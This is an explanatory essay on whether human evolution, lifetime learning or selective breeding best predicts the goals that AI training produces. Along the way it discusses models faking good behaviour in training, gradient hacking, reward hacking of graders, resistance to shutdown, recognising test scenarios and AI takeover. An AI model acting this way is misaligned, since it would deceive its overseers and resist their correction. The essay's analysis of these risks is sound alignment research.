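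He argues partly from precedent. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed flying machines. People also invented the learning algorithms behind AI's well-known successes. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, used a complicated mixture of learning methods, and people wrote every part of it except perhaps the values of some settings.

He also explains why this pattern should continue. Automated search suits programs that are too complicated for people to write but run quickly enough to be tried millions of times. An image classifier is a good candidate because it runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture what trucks look like from every side. A learning algorithm is a poor one because it may run for weeks on a supercomputer and relies on fairly simple principles, such as that things seen once are likely to turn up again. If every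 trial had to build an understanding of the world from scratch, it might take months, and programmers would inspect each result and form hypotheses rather than wait decades for a blind search.

Byrnes says the comparison with evolution might hold in one case, where the outer search produces a system that already knows a great deal when switched on and can also keep extending its knowledge indefinitely without further help. He doubts this will happen for two reasons. First, training for knowledge works against training for the ability to learn. If training rewards a system for answering questions about a biology textbook, the more biology the system already knows, the less it gains by learning from the book. Second, developers would have to solve the hardest problem twice, once in the outer algorithm they wrote and again in an inner algorithm they did not understand.

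Commenters objected that automated search over algorithms does occur. One cited AutoML-Zero, a Google project that evolved learning programs from basic mathematical operations. The same commenter cited a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard way of training an agent by comparing its successive predictions. Byrnes replied that the Co-Reyes search had chosen only one formula, which he calculated to contain at most 104 bits of information, or 104 yes-or-no choices. He said that people had written the thousands of lines of code around it and had deliberately made sure the search could express methods they already knew to be good. By his definition, the search was adjusting a human design.

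Another commenter raised a harder case, GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It could read a thousand-word article and then answer questions about it, a form of learning that gradient descent produced without anyone designing it. Byrnes answered that GPT-3 was combining ideas it already had. A person can make sense of a banana-shaped hat at first sight, but cannot learn linear algebra without lasting changes to the brain, because each new concept builds on earlier ones. The commenter saw no reason why a model could not store the new concepts in an external memory without changing its weights.

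Later progress has favoured the critic. Developers generally keep a language model's weights fixed while people use it, yet much of the recent gain in ability has come from letting models compute for longer during use. Present systems are therefore closer to the route Byrnes thought unlikely than to the one he expected. He concedes that the comparison with evolution would "plausibly be OK after all" if AI development followed the route he thought unlikely.

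Byrnes's essay is only about how people will make AGI, not what the AGI will want. A commenter who rejected evolution as a model of AI development still thought it a good illustration of how inner misalignment arises, and Byrnes confirmed that he was arguing only about development. He expects difficult inner alignment problems whether or not that development resembles evolution. In the brain, he worries less about misalignment between evolution and the whole organism than about misalignment between the older brain regions that supply rewards and the neocortex that learns from them. He considers this a different problem but not an easier one.

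### Pope's two training runs

In 2022 Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, applied the comparison between AI training and a single lifetime to goals. He argued that evolution shaped people's learning process and reward circuits, which then shaped their values, so someone who already knew a person's learning process, reward circuits and surroundings would learn nothing about that person's values from the history of the species. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network itself, as experience adjusts a brain.

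Pope also thought evolution had almost no chance of making people care about fitness. Selection can only act on differences, and no early human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none could have valued it more than others did. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that a genome would have to ensure that an adult wanted one highly abstract goal in any surroundings. That may be impossible for a genome of reasonable size, even though a brain with such a goal could exist. The equivalent in AI would be trying to align a model only by choosing its architecture and training settings, which nobody is doing.

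Lifetime learning also supplies more cases than evolution does. Humanity evolved once, but billions of people have each acquired values under somewhat different conditions, and researchers can study them today. They are not independent samples, since they share nearly the same brain plan and innate drives. Pope admitted that humans occupy a tiny region of the space of possible minds, but replied that a single evolutionary history covers even less of it. He roughly estimated that human learning should get about 60% of the weight in judging how goals relate to training objectives, evolution about 4%, and other evidence the rest. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

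In a 2023 reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, Pope argued that ancestral and modern humans are two sets of training runs, with the same learning process but different data, because no individual lived in both environments. He thought the central mistake in the argument from evolution was that people often speak as if natural selection trained humans in the ancestral environment and then deployed them in the modern one, where they misbehaved.

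The taste for sugar shows the difference. In every child, genes build a circuit that produces reward when the tongue detects sugar. An ancestral child who eats berries gets the reward and learns to look for berries, and a modern child learns to look for ice cream in the same way. Each child wants the food that brought it reward, so neither has generalized in a surprising way. A real case of training followed by deployment would be an adult who grew up on berries and then saw ice cream for the first time. That adult would not want ice cream before tasting it, and would start to want it only because human brains keep learning.

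Pope argued that two systems trained on different data will usually differ more from each other than one system's behavior differs between two situations. Confusing these two kinds of difference therefore leads people to expect AI systems to behave less predictably than they do. He concluded from the ice cream example that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He did not think this would be easy, because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly how they work.

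A critic of Pope's suggested instead that, for a language model, training could correspond to evolutionary history and each conversation to a lifetime. The move from ancestral to modern surroundings would then resemble deployment again. How well this comparison fits depends on how much a model learns while people use it. What a model learns in one conversation is small compared with what its weights hold, and is usually lost afterwards, so Pope's comparison fits present systems better. It would fit less well if models came to learn for months without changes to their weights.

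### What remains of the argument

If Pope is right, the contrast between ancestral and modern diets is no longer evidence that a trained system will abandon its goals in new surroundings. It is still evidence that a reward can stop serving its purpose, as the reward for sweetness did. AI developers can create the same problem whenever they reuse a reward function with new data. The critic who compared conversations to lifetimes accepted that an agent doing what it is rewarded for is not inner-misaligned, but still expected developers to reward the wrong things because they would choose rewards that were simple to specify.

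Within a single lifetime, people also acquire values that their innate rewards did not specify. Pope gives the example of a button that would stimulate a person's reward circuits as strongly as possible but would also kill a member of their family. Most people would refuse to press it. Reward helped them learn to love the relative, but they now act on that love even when it means less reward. Pope counts them as misaligned because their learned values depart from reward, which is the outer criterion in this comparison. He says he is not claiming that humans are inner aligned, or that looking at humans shows inner alignment to be easy.

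Some learned values are far from any innate drive. One commenter gave the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries about the value humanity loses for every year it delays settling other star systems. No one gets frequent reward for progress towards that goal. Another commenter replied that such goals come through culture, which took thousands of years just to develop the idea of a long future that people might affect, and that developers could train an AI to imitate the reasoning that leads to them. This explains how the goal arose, but it also shows that reasoning and culture can lead a learner to goals that nobody could have inferred from its reward circuits.

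Pope disputes how alien such values are likely to be. Someone who grew up loving dogs may form many unexpected opinions but is unlikely to want a future without dogs, and Pope does not expect greater power to change that. A commenter tested the idea by imagining a snake with human intelligence that attends human schools. Pope agreed that the snake would probably value very different things from its classmates, because its reward circuits differ from theirs. An AI also lacks human reward circuits, so the values people develop through an ordinary upbringing are weak evidence about an AI's values, unless the developers' rewards have a similar effect to those circuits.

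### Shard theory

Byrnes's and Pope's view of the brain contributed to shard theory, an account of how values form that Pope developed in 2022 with fellow alignment researcher Alex Turner. The theory assumes that the parts of the brain that hold knowledge and plans start out largely blank and learn by predicting sensory input and by reinforcement.

When a toddler happens to grab a bottle of juice and drink from it, the sugar triggers reward, which strengthens the brain activity that came just before, including the impulse to reach for the bottle on seeing it. The next time the toddler sees the bottle, the impulse is stronger. As the child learns more about the world, the same influence can work through plans, such as asking a parent or walking to the fridge. Shard theorists call this learned influence on decisions a shard. It is active in situations like the ones in which reward formed it,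 and it competes or cooperates with other shards, such as one for being near friends. Shards in this sense are learned, unlike Yudkowsky's "thousand shards of desire", which were drives that evolution had installed.

The child ends up wanting juice and company rather than reward, because reward strengthened thoughts about juice and company. Turner explained human indifference to genetic fitness in the same way. A person who never thinks about fitness cannot come to value it, because reward has no such thoughts to strengthen. This part of the account is more hopeful for AI, because language models learn about human values from text and so have the relevant concepts during training. But a model can represent human values without adopting them, much as an anthropologist can understand a taboo without following it.

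Shard theory made the course of training a subject of alignment research. If values form around whatever a system is thinking about when it gets reward, developers should consider the order of its experiences and its early rewards, as well as the final objective. The theory isn't yet detailed enough to predict which thoughts a given reward will strengthen. In the maze with red doors, for instance, the agent sees a door and the colour red together, and a shard could form around either.

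### Dogs and the case for selective breeding

In January 2026 a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book proposed selective breeding as the counterpart of AI training. Breeders choose both the trait they want and the conditions in which animals display it. Developers likewise choose the pretraining text and the reward functions and tasks used in reinforcement learning. Natural selection involves no deliberate choice, so its results are weak evidence of what happens when someone is trying to produce a particular trait.

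The author uses dogs as a test case. Over roughly ten thousand years with people, dogs have developed strong oxytocin responses to human faces, and they have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of those that do were bred for aggression. The author thinks it misses the point to ask whether dogs maximize their genetic fitness, because breeders selected for good behaviour in homes and on farms. Drawing on Turner's work on reward, the author sees a similar mistake in expecting a trained AI to pursue its reward signal everywhere.

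Comparing AI training to a human lifetime leaves out developers' control over what to reward. A person's innate rewards are fixed, and some encourage cruelty, cheating or domination, so parents often have to work against them. Developers might even reward better conduct than any human shows, much as breeders produced tiny dogs that could never have survived in the wild. The author still considers gradient descent more precise than breeding, for reasons given in the next section.

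Dogs are a less reassuring example if one imagines them far more capable than people. The author concedes that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace its owners with better ones, who loved it and played with it more than any human could. It might neglect, alter or kill humanity while building a world full of happy dogs and ideal companions. It would still have the affection that people bred into dogs, but directed at something that resembled an owner rather than at its actual owners. The author suggests that breeders making dogs more intelligent would have time to improve the dogs' goals along the way, and that developers could similarly pause to check a model's alignment as its abilities grew.

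### The Siberian foxes

Dog breeding was slow and mostly unrecorded, so a deliberate experiment on foxes shows more clearly what selection for friendliness can do. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began it in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most from a fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut, who worked on the project from its early years and later led it, published an account in 1999.

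Researchers tested each fox pup every month, starting at one month old, by offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months they graded the foxes, from those that fled or bit to those that wagged their tails and whined. They later added an "elite" grade for foxes that sought people out, whimpered for attention and licked their handlers. Only about 4 or 5% of the males and 20% of the females went on to breed. The team gave the foxes little human contact and no training, so that any change in tameness would come from inheritance.

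Elite foxes made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and some 45,000 foxes, the share was 70 to 80%. Strong selection for one observable kind of behaviour had produced animals that approached people rather than just tolerating them.

Trut also reported floppy ears, curly tails and patches of white fur, none of which the team had selected for. The cause is uncertain. Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the founding foxes descended from animals that Canadian fur farmers had bred for decades, and that some of these traits were present before Belyaev began. Even so, selecting for one trait can produce others that the breeders did not intend.

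A MIRI staff member, giving a personal view, objected to the comparison with breeding mainly because developers may shape the behaviour they measure while something they cannot see develops differently. Tigers' bright orange coats evolved to hide them from deer, which cannot easily tell orange from green, but the coats are conspicuous to animals with better colour vision. Breeders start with a familiar animal, and even they produced pugs that struggle to breathe. A critic replied that developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which no dog breeder could do. That gives developers much finer control, but they still have to know which examples to include.

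The foxes also did not know what the test was for, so a fox could not pretend to be tame at seven months in order to have pups and bite people later. The experiment therefore cannot show how well selection works on animals that try to influence the result. An AI that understood its training could pretend to be well behaved during training and act differently later.

### What Christiano claimed about breeding

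The comparison of AI training to breeding is older than the 2026 post. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, raised it in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He called natural selection a relatively weak analogy, mainly because people can deliberately shape machine learning. He wrote that breeding would be a better analogy and that it seemed to suggest "a different and much more tentative conclusion".

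Christiano's example was a programme that bred humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to let others correct them. He thought these people would quite likely stay that way across the range of behaviour that humans show today. If the smartest of them carefully ran the programme at every stage, he thought it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. In an earlier online exchange, he had said that breeding an animal for docility should be much easier than breeding it to care about a precise and complicated goal. The foxes fit that claim, since tameness is about as simple a target as a breeder could choose.

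Christiano claimed less in this passage than a refutation of the argument from evolution, though readers sometimes treat it as one. He said he was stating his disagreements mostly without argument, and that most were not part of his central hopes for alignment. He expected breeding to fail eventually. In the same essay he agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He also agreed that a sufficiently capable system would perform well in training under a very wide range of motives, because doing so would help it keep its influence. A breeder could no longer learn much from how animals like that behaved in the test.

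### How the choice changes the forecast

Suppose developers reward a model for honest answers to questions they can check. Someone who reasons from natural selection expects the model to end up wanting something that merely accompanied approved answers, and has no reason to expect that pursuing it will look much like honesty in other situations. Someone who reasons from breeding expects honest behaviour in conditions similar to the tests and surprises in anything nobody measured. Someone who reasons from learning within a lifetime expects the model to value whatever the reward strengthened. If the graders sometimes approved confident errors, the model may have learned to like sounding confident.

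These forecasts also call for different work. People who compare training to breeding would test more widely and repeat the selection as the model becomes more capable. Someone who compares it to learning over a lifetime would look for mistaken rewards and study what the model had already learned when it received them. The comparison with natural selection offers little such guidance because no one was running that process, which is partly why people who use it tend to conclude that developers should not rely on training at all.

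Lifetime learning is the closest match for how training changes a network. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* noted that both brains and language models start with locally random connections, change them by local rules, learn by prediction and reinforcement, and take in a great deal of language. Breeding better matches the designer's control over what to reward. We can't use either analogy to predict how a system will behave once it is more capable than the people training it, because no child or dog has been in that position.

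The choice also depends on the unsettled question of how much people's values come from their genes and how much from learning within their lifetimes. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a 2023 discussion started by the user CuriousApe11, Byrnes wrote that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, including the brain's layout and its reward function. He contrasted this with the view of Steven Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby that learning within a lifetime matters less, and he placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that view. If the genome specifies much of what people want, natural selection shaped human values fairly directly, and Pope's two training runs would explain less of the difference between ancestral and modern behaviour.

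## How gradient descent differs from natural selection

Under simple assumptions, natural selection moves a population in the same direction that gradient descent would move a network. People who cite human evolution as a reason to expect misaligned AI rely on a similarity of this kind, because they expect whatever separated human goals from reproduction to operate in AI training too. But the two processes also differ in ways that matter for the argument, and some of the differences support it.

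### Selection as a noisy form of gradient descent

Suppose that the organisms in a population differ in some trait x, such as leg length, and that offspring inherit their parent's value. The average is m, and each organism differs from it by a small random amount ε. The variance of these differences, which is their average square, is σ². If organisms leave offspring in proportion to their fitness F(x), the average in the next generation is

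m′ = E[x F(x)] / E[F(x)]

where E is an average over the present population. Because the differences are small, fitness is close to a straight line around the average:

F(m + ε) ≈ F(m) + ε F′(m)

Here F′(m) is the slope of fitness at m. Substituting this into the first formula, and using the fact that ε averages zero while ε² averages σ², gives

m′ − m ≈ σ² F′(m) / F(m)

The fraction on the right is the slope of ln F, the natural logarithm of fitness. If leg length has a variance of 4 square centimetres and every extra centimetre raises fitness by 1%, average leg length increases by 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 centimetres per generation. When many traits vary independently with the same variance σ², the slope becomes a gradient, a list with one slope for each trait, and the trait averages shift by σ² times the gradient of ln F.

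Gradient descent takes the same step if the error is −ln F and the learning rate, the small number that multiplies the slope, is σ². The spread of a single gene also follows this rule, because the p(1 − p) in its formula is the variance of a gene that each organism either carries or lacks.

Biologists call the slope of log fitness the selection gradient, which appears in *Glossary master* (2024), a list of symbols from evolutionary genetics. Traits in real animals vary by different amounts and vary together, so a population may not move exactly along the gradient. If animals with long legs also tend to inherit heavy bones, selection for long legs will make bones heavier.

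Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved a similar result for a single neural network in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020). Their procedure mutates the network by adding an independent random number, with variance σ², to every weight. It keeps the mutation if the error does not rise. If the error rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise restores the earlier weights. As the mutations shrink, the weights approach gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise.

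They checked this on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. With 90 weights, individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. A network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights gave the same result. Larger mutations make the match worse, but the network can still learn unless they are very large. The proof doesn't cover populations of networks that exchange information, or mutations that change a network's layout. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic derive another equivalence, in a limiting case, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of data.

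Oly Sourbut, an alignment researcher, worked out the conditions under which natural selection would be equivalent to gradient descent. Each genome's fitness must stay fixed, whatever other organisms do. Genomes must vary continuously and have a fixed length, and mutations must be vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction. The population can have only one or two members, and no genes may pass between lineages. The limits on population size and gene exchange are unnecessary if genes eventually mix through the whole population, which rules out new species. Sourbut accepts that real natural selection does not fully meet any of the original conditions.

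A critic thought "equivalence" was too strong a word. In ordinary training, the noise comes from the choice of examples, so two weights that the same examples affect in the same way will move together, whereas random mutations move them independently. The critic was also unsurprised that the gradient appears in the result, because if a method tests small random changes and favours no direction in advance, only the gradient can give its steps a direction. On this view, the mathematics describes how a score rises and would apply just as well to a process that designed bottle caps, so it can't be used to predict what goals a mind will have.

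Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks the analogy with evolution explains a good deal about AI training. Networks lose old skills when developers train them on a new task, much as species lose structures that a new environment makes useless. Training a model to withstand attacks usually makes it somewhat worse at ordinary tasks, and antibiotic resistance similarly makes bacteria less fit in ordinary conditions. A commenter replied that Kwa had fitted these parallels to facts people already knew, and that anyone who knows a little about neural networks doesn't need them.

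### What a finite sample can find

The derivation above uses averages over a whole population, but a real search has only a limited number of variants. Suppose it tries N random variants of a network with d weights and averages the changes, giving more weight to those that scored better. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split the resulting step into a useful part, which lies along the gradient, and a random part at right angles to it. If the useful part has length 1, the random part typically has length √((d − 1)/N). The cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here it is about

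√(N / (N + d))

When a step is estimated by testing 10,000 random variants of a network with a billion weights, it points about 89.8 degrees away from the true gradient, so almost all of it is noise. Gradient descent calculates the slope for all billion weights at once, using a few times the computation needed to run the network.

*On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) measured how close such steps come to the gradient. The paper used an evolution strategy, which is a search of the kind just described, to train a network of 3,274,634 weights to recognise handwritten digits, with 10,000 variants per step. The formula gives a cosine of about 0.055, and the measured correlation was 0.039. The network still reached 96.99% accuracy, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent after the same number of steps, because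 over many steps the random parts partly cancel while the useful parts add up. Ordinary training is also noisy, since the gradients from two random batches of images had a correlation of only 0.39.

Far smaller samples can improve a pretrained language model. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used 30 variants per step on models with up to eight billion weights, for which the formula gives a cosine of about 0.00006. Their method raised the accuracy of a model with seven billion weights from 31.2% to 66.8% on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The best gradient-based reinforcement learning method they tried reached 55.1%.

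Dailey and colleagues found that in runs like these, all 30 variants could be worse than the model they came from while that model kept improving. A random change of a given size did about the same damage in any direction, so the remaining differences between variants still indicated which directions were better. Smaller changes produced more variants that beat the original, but progress was slower. Natural selection cannot work this way because the offspring themselves form the next generation, so if they are all worse than their parents, the population has got worse.

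The success of such small samples probably depends on pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) attributes similar results to the small number of directions that matter once a model has most of the abilities it needs. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), by contrast, found that pretraining itself needs large populations. The random parts of the steps can also do harm. According to *Hyper-ES* (2026), they accumulate and can carry a model far from where it started, even when it has made little progress on the task.

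### Directed change

Kwa has also listed ways in which AI training is more precise than evolution, and thinks they leave developers in a much better position. Such a difference can weaken the argument that AIs will have misaligned goals if it removes a cause of the mismatch between human goals and what evolution selected for. A difference that leaves those causes in place can still weaken predictions of how far an AI's goals will depart from the intended ones and how much harm will follow.

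Gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight, whereas mutations are random and selection keeps some of them. A proxy goal can still survive training. If every door in a maze is red, even a perfectly calculated gradient would not favour reaching the door over reaching something red. The difference between gradient descent and selection therefore doesn't affect the inference that training can produce misaligned goals. It does weaken forecasts, based on evolution, of how misaligned those goals will be, because gradient descent can correct errors too small for selection to act on reliably and makes fewer accidental changes.

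One commenter went further, arguing that if caring more about fitness would have helped people spread their genes, a more efficient version of natural selection would presumably have made them care more. Gradient descent may be such a process, but it would bring a model closer to its training objective, which is seldom exactly what the developers want.

Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for keeping its answers close to the length of the shortest correct one. Gradient-based reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, which scored well. Evolution strategies did not, perhaps because a trick scores well under that method only if it also works in slightly altered copies of the model. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model also prevented the nonsense, so gradients do not make such tricks inevitable. Still, evolution strategies, which more closely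 resemble natural selection, were less prone to exploit a flaw in the reward in this case.

### Selfish genes and circuits that resist training

Natural selection can favour a gene that harms the organism carrying it. One evolutionary biologist compares such genes with parts of a neural network that might resist training. Normally, each of an animal's two versions of a gene enters half of its eggs or sperm. The t haplotype, a cluster of mouse genes inherited together, ends up in more than half of the surviving sperm because it kills sperm that lack it. It spreads even though the sperm that carry it swim badly. Some maize chromosomes are more likely to end up in the egg because they have knobs that attach early to the machinery of cell division.

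Recombination, the shuffling of genes before they enter eggs and sperm, limits how easily a gene can spread at the organism's expense. A gene that is combined with different genes each generation usually spreads only by helping to build a fit organism.

The biologist suggests that a circuit, a group of weights that work together, might last because changing it would raise the error, and might gradually become harder to change. When a model, or part of one, influences its own training in this way, alignment researchers call it gradient hacking. A commenter cited a precedent in Eurisko, an early 1980s program that rated its own rules of thumb. One rule listed itself as the discoverer of other rules and so received a very high rating.

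The comparison between circuits and selfish genes is weak because circuits don't copy themselves, which is how selfish genes spread. Gradient descent adjusts any weight if doing so would lower the error, regardless of which circuit the weight belongs to. A circuit with both useful and harmful effects may well survive, but only because of the useful ones. The biologist calls the comparison speculative and finds no direct counterpart to recombination in gradient descent. Selfish genes also did not cause people to use contraception, so their absence from networks does not weaken the argument from human evolution.

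The biologist treats a model that understands its training and acts to avoid being changed as a separate case, and compares it to a cancer that evades the immune system. Such behavior would not require any competition between circuits.

### A small genome and a large network

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, puts the human genome at about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four letters, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, about a thousand times as much as the genome.

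A genome specifies a learner, while a model's weights produce its behaviour directly. Evolution had to fit each human drive into a short genetic description, which is one reason those drives don't match reproductive fitness. Gradient descent doesn't have this constraint, so the analogy is weaker evidence that AI systems will have misaligned goals. They still could, because a proxy can be easier to pursue and quicker to learn than the real objective. Some models are also trained indirectly, using another network's predictions of people's preferences, and mistakes in those predictions can shape what the model learns.

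The two processes may also favour different kinds of solution. A mutation can set off a long chain of events in a growing body, and selection will keep it if the result is good. A network has a limited number of steps to produce each token. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement estimates about 500 for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers with roughly four operations in each. A commenter argued from such limits that training favours short, shallow circuits, and that researchers looking for hidden optimizers inside networks are looking in the wrong place. This argument was stronger when models answered immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can use each token in later calculations, so it can carry out a much longer search.

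### Whether the limits of evolution made humans kind

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans came to value love and honesty because of features of natural selection that gradient descent lacks, so they don't take the human case as a reason for optimism about AI. Ancestral humans did better if others saw them as good friends. A small genome could not hold a complete guide to lying, and humans had to seem honest before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. Genes that made people really care about their friends and about honesty were a simple way to make them seem trustworthy. Gradient descent can instill an enormous number of conversational patterns in a model, so it depends less on that simple solution.

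Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect training AIs in simulated tribes to give them human values. Biologists do not know everything that made humans kind, and evolution would probably produce a different result if it ran again from jellyfish. Most animals did not evolve humanlike kindness, and lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs. Yudkowsky and Soares also do not think human text will supply the missing causes, since a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk, and could learn to predict friendly people without becoming friendly.

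The supplement's account of honesty is a conjecture, and it describes evolutionary biologists as still exploring guesses. If the account is right, it undermines the hope that AI will be kind because humans are, but it does not add evidence that AI will be misaligned. Anyone who discounts human kindness as evidence about AI because the genome was small should also ask whether the small genome explains why humans do not pursue fitness.

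Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the two cases are not symmetrical, because an AI can miss its objective in many ways, while kindness needs particular causes. This is a reasonable point about a process that nobody directs, but AI developers direct the training of their networks. They can also make use of a network's capacity for detail by giving it examples of honest behaviour in many circumstances, including ones in which a simple rule would go wrong.

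### Feedback and the choice of what to train

Human evolution worked one generation at a time, and most of what each person learned was lost when they died. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that selection among human ancestors could add only a handful of bits to the genome per generation. When a language model is trained, gradient descent uses each batch of text to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error.

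Kwa imagines that developers find an AI doing something terrible but not catastrophic, such as murdering people. They could train it on a large set of situations in which it should not murder. An animal breeder with the same problem would have to wait dozens of generations for helpful mutations to appear and spread. Those mutations would act through the brain's structure, so they might also do damage elsewhere.

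A critic answered that running the same crude process faster does not make it more precise. This is right about faults that nobody has noticed, so faster feedback does not weaken the inference that AIs will have misaligned goals. Faster feedback does weaken a forecast that known faults will grow until they become disastrous. Kwa accepts that this depends on how quickly new problems appear, because developers could still fall behind.

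The choice of data and objective matters more, because it can remove the ambiguity that lets a proxy survive, as adding blue doors to the maze would. No one arranged for early humans to encounter contraceptives while their drives were evolving. The inference from human evolution is therefore much weaker for any proxy that developers test in this way, but it is just as strong for proxies they do not think of and for situations too dangerous to create.

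Kwa adds that developers can train a model against other AI systems that try to make it misbehave. Predators gave human ancestors similar training in avoiding death, but no animal was trying to trick them into having fewer children. Kwa thinks this is why people's fear of death is much more robust than their desire to reproduce. Another commenter replied that ideas had put that kind of pressure on reproduction. An idea can spread even if it leads people to have fewer children, and long exposure to such ideas did not give humans a firm desire to maximise their fitness. Training against AI opponents could fail in the same way if the model later faces pressures its opponents never applied.

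### Access to the weights

In a 2023 essay, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that AI is easy to control, partly because developers can read and change every weight. Someone training an animal can only reward or punish it and see what happens. They wrote that if people could observe and modify everything in a human brain, they could calculate which changes to its connections would produce a desired change in behaviour. Developers can already do this with a neural network, so the essay calls it a "white box". Belrose and Pope also expected gradient descent to remove a hidden plan, because the parts of the network that carried it could do something more useful for the training task.

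Belrose later said that these arguments do not depend on future AI resembling a language model. Even developers who could only change a system's instructions would have an advantage over anyone trying to influence a person, because they could run many controlled experiments.

In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes replied that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that the brain does not necessarily erase it during the millions of thoughts that follow. This is a good counterexample if learning in brains is enough like gradient descent, as Pope's own comparison between training and a human lifetime suggests. Byrnes was also pessimistic for a separate reason: competition and poor coordination could lead to an AI takeover even if controlling AI were technically easy.

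Soares made a simpler objection in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*. He agreed that having a network's weights was a reason for hope, but said there was a huge gap between having them and understanding what the network does, and that research to close it was slow. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* adds that a sufficiently capable AI would recognise a simulated chance to take over, so developers could not use simulations to learn what it would do with a real chance.

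The phrase "a desired change in behaviour" is also a problem. Gradient descent can calculate how to change a network's behaviour on the examples developers supply, but this does not guarantee the desired behaviour on other inputs.

Access to the weights does not change the inference about what training produces, but it does change what developers can do afterwards. They can test a model in many situations, return to a saved copy and retrain it. Natural selection could not examine early humans, find a dangerous liking for sugar and start again from an earlier version. Many current models also write out their reasoning, which developers can check, although training a model too hard on this writing may make it a less faithful record. These options weaken a forecast of severe harm from faults that tests can reveal, but they are less reassuring when a model can recognise the tests.

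### Whether the system can represent the goal

Early humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so neither selection nor reward could make them value it. A language model, by contrast, has learned a great deal about honesty from pretraining on human text by the time developers reward it for honest answers, so reward can strengthen a concept the model already has.

This difference probably weakens the inference to misaligned goals more than any other, because it removes what may have been the main obstacle in the human case. An agent that learns a maze from scratch may settle on a proxy before it can represent the real goal, much as animals did, but a language model already has most of its concepts when it receives its first reward. Developers would lose this advantage if they began reinforcement learning with an untrained network.

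The same training text also describes tests, graders and how AI systems are trained, so a model can represent the goal of giving whatever answer the grader will approve. Whenever graders make mistakes, that goal fits the rewards better than honesty does. Human evolution offers no precedent for a learner that can represent both the intended goal and the process training it.

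## Whether human evolution predicts a sudden failure of alignment

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted a "sharp left turn" in AI development. He expects some AI system to begin working well in situations very unlike its training, and its alignment to fail as this happens. The claim about ability and the claim about alignment draw on different parts of human history.

The claim about ability is that a single system will master subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, without explicit training for its most skilled feats. Soares points out that humans landed on the Moon although natural selection never selected for skill in rocket engineering. He adds that what animals can do increased sharply when humans arrived. With machines, people can fly far faster and higher than other animals and carry far more weight.

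Soares supports the claim about alignment with the mismatch between human goals and inclusive genetic fitness. He stresses that this mismatch persisted after people became able to reason about fitness. Better understanding changed what they could do but did not make them want fitness.

An AI's abilities could leap while its goals stayed as its developers intended, or its goals could drift while its abilities improved steadily over years. Soares expects alignment to fail "in the same stroke" as abilities leap, but human history gives this claim less support. People had farms, cities and ships for thousands of years while their numbers grew, and birth rates too low to sustain a population became common only recently. Soares could answer that human drives were never aimed at fitness and that only the consequences came late. Even so, a similar delay, measured in AI progress, would give developers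 some chance to notice the problem.

Soares also has an argument that doesn't depend on history. The same principles of good reasoning apply to many different tasks, much as the same arithmetic applies to apples and to people, so training keeps pushing a system towards good reasoning. Nothing pushes its goals towards the developers' goals with similar force, because good reasoning serves almost any goal. He also expects better reasoning to undo some safety training. Staying in operation is an instrumental subgoal, meaning one that helps with almost any other goal, so a more capable system would have a reason to resist the shutdown that developers had trained it to accept.

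Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games. The systems follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove them from a game and answer moral questions correctly, so the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Soares thinks such results are little evidence of what happens after the sharp left turn. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without such a turn.

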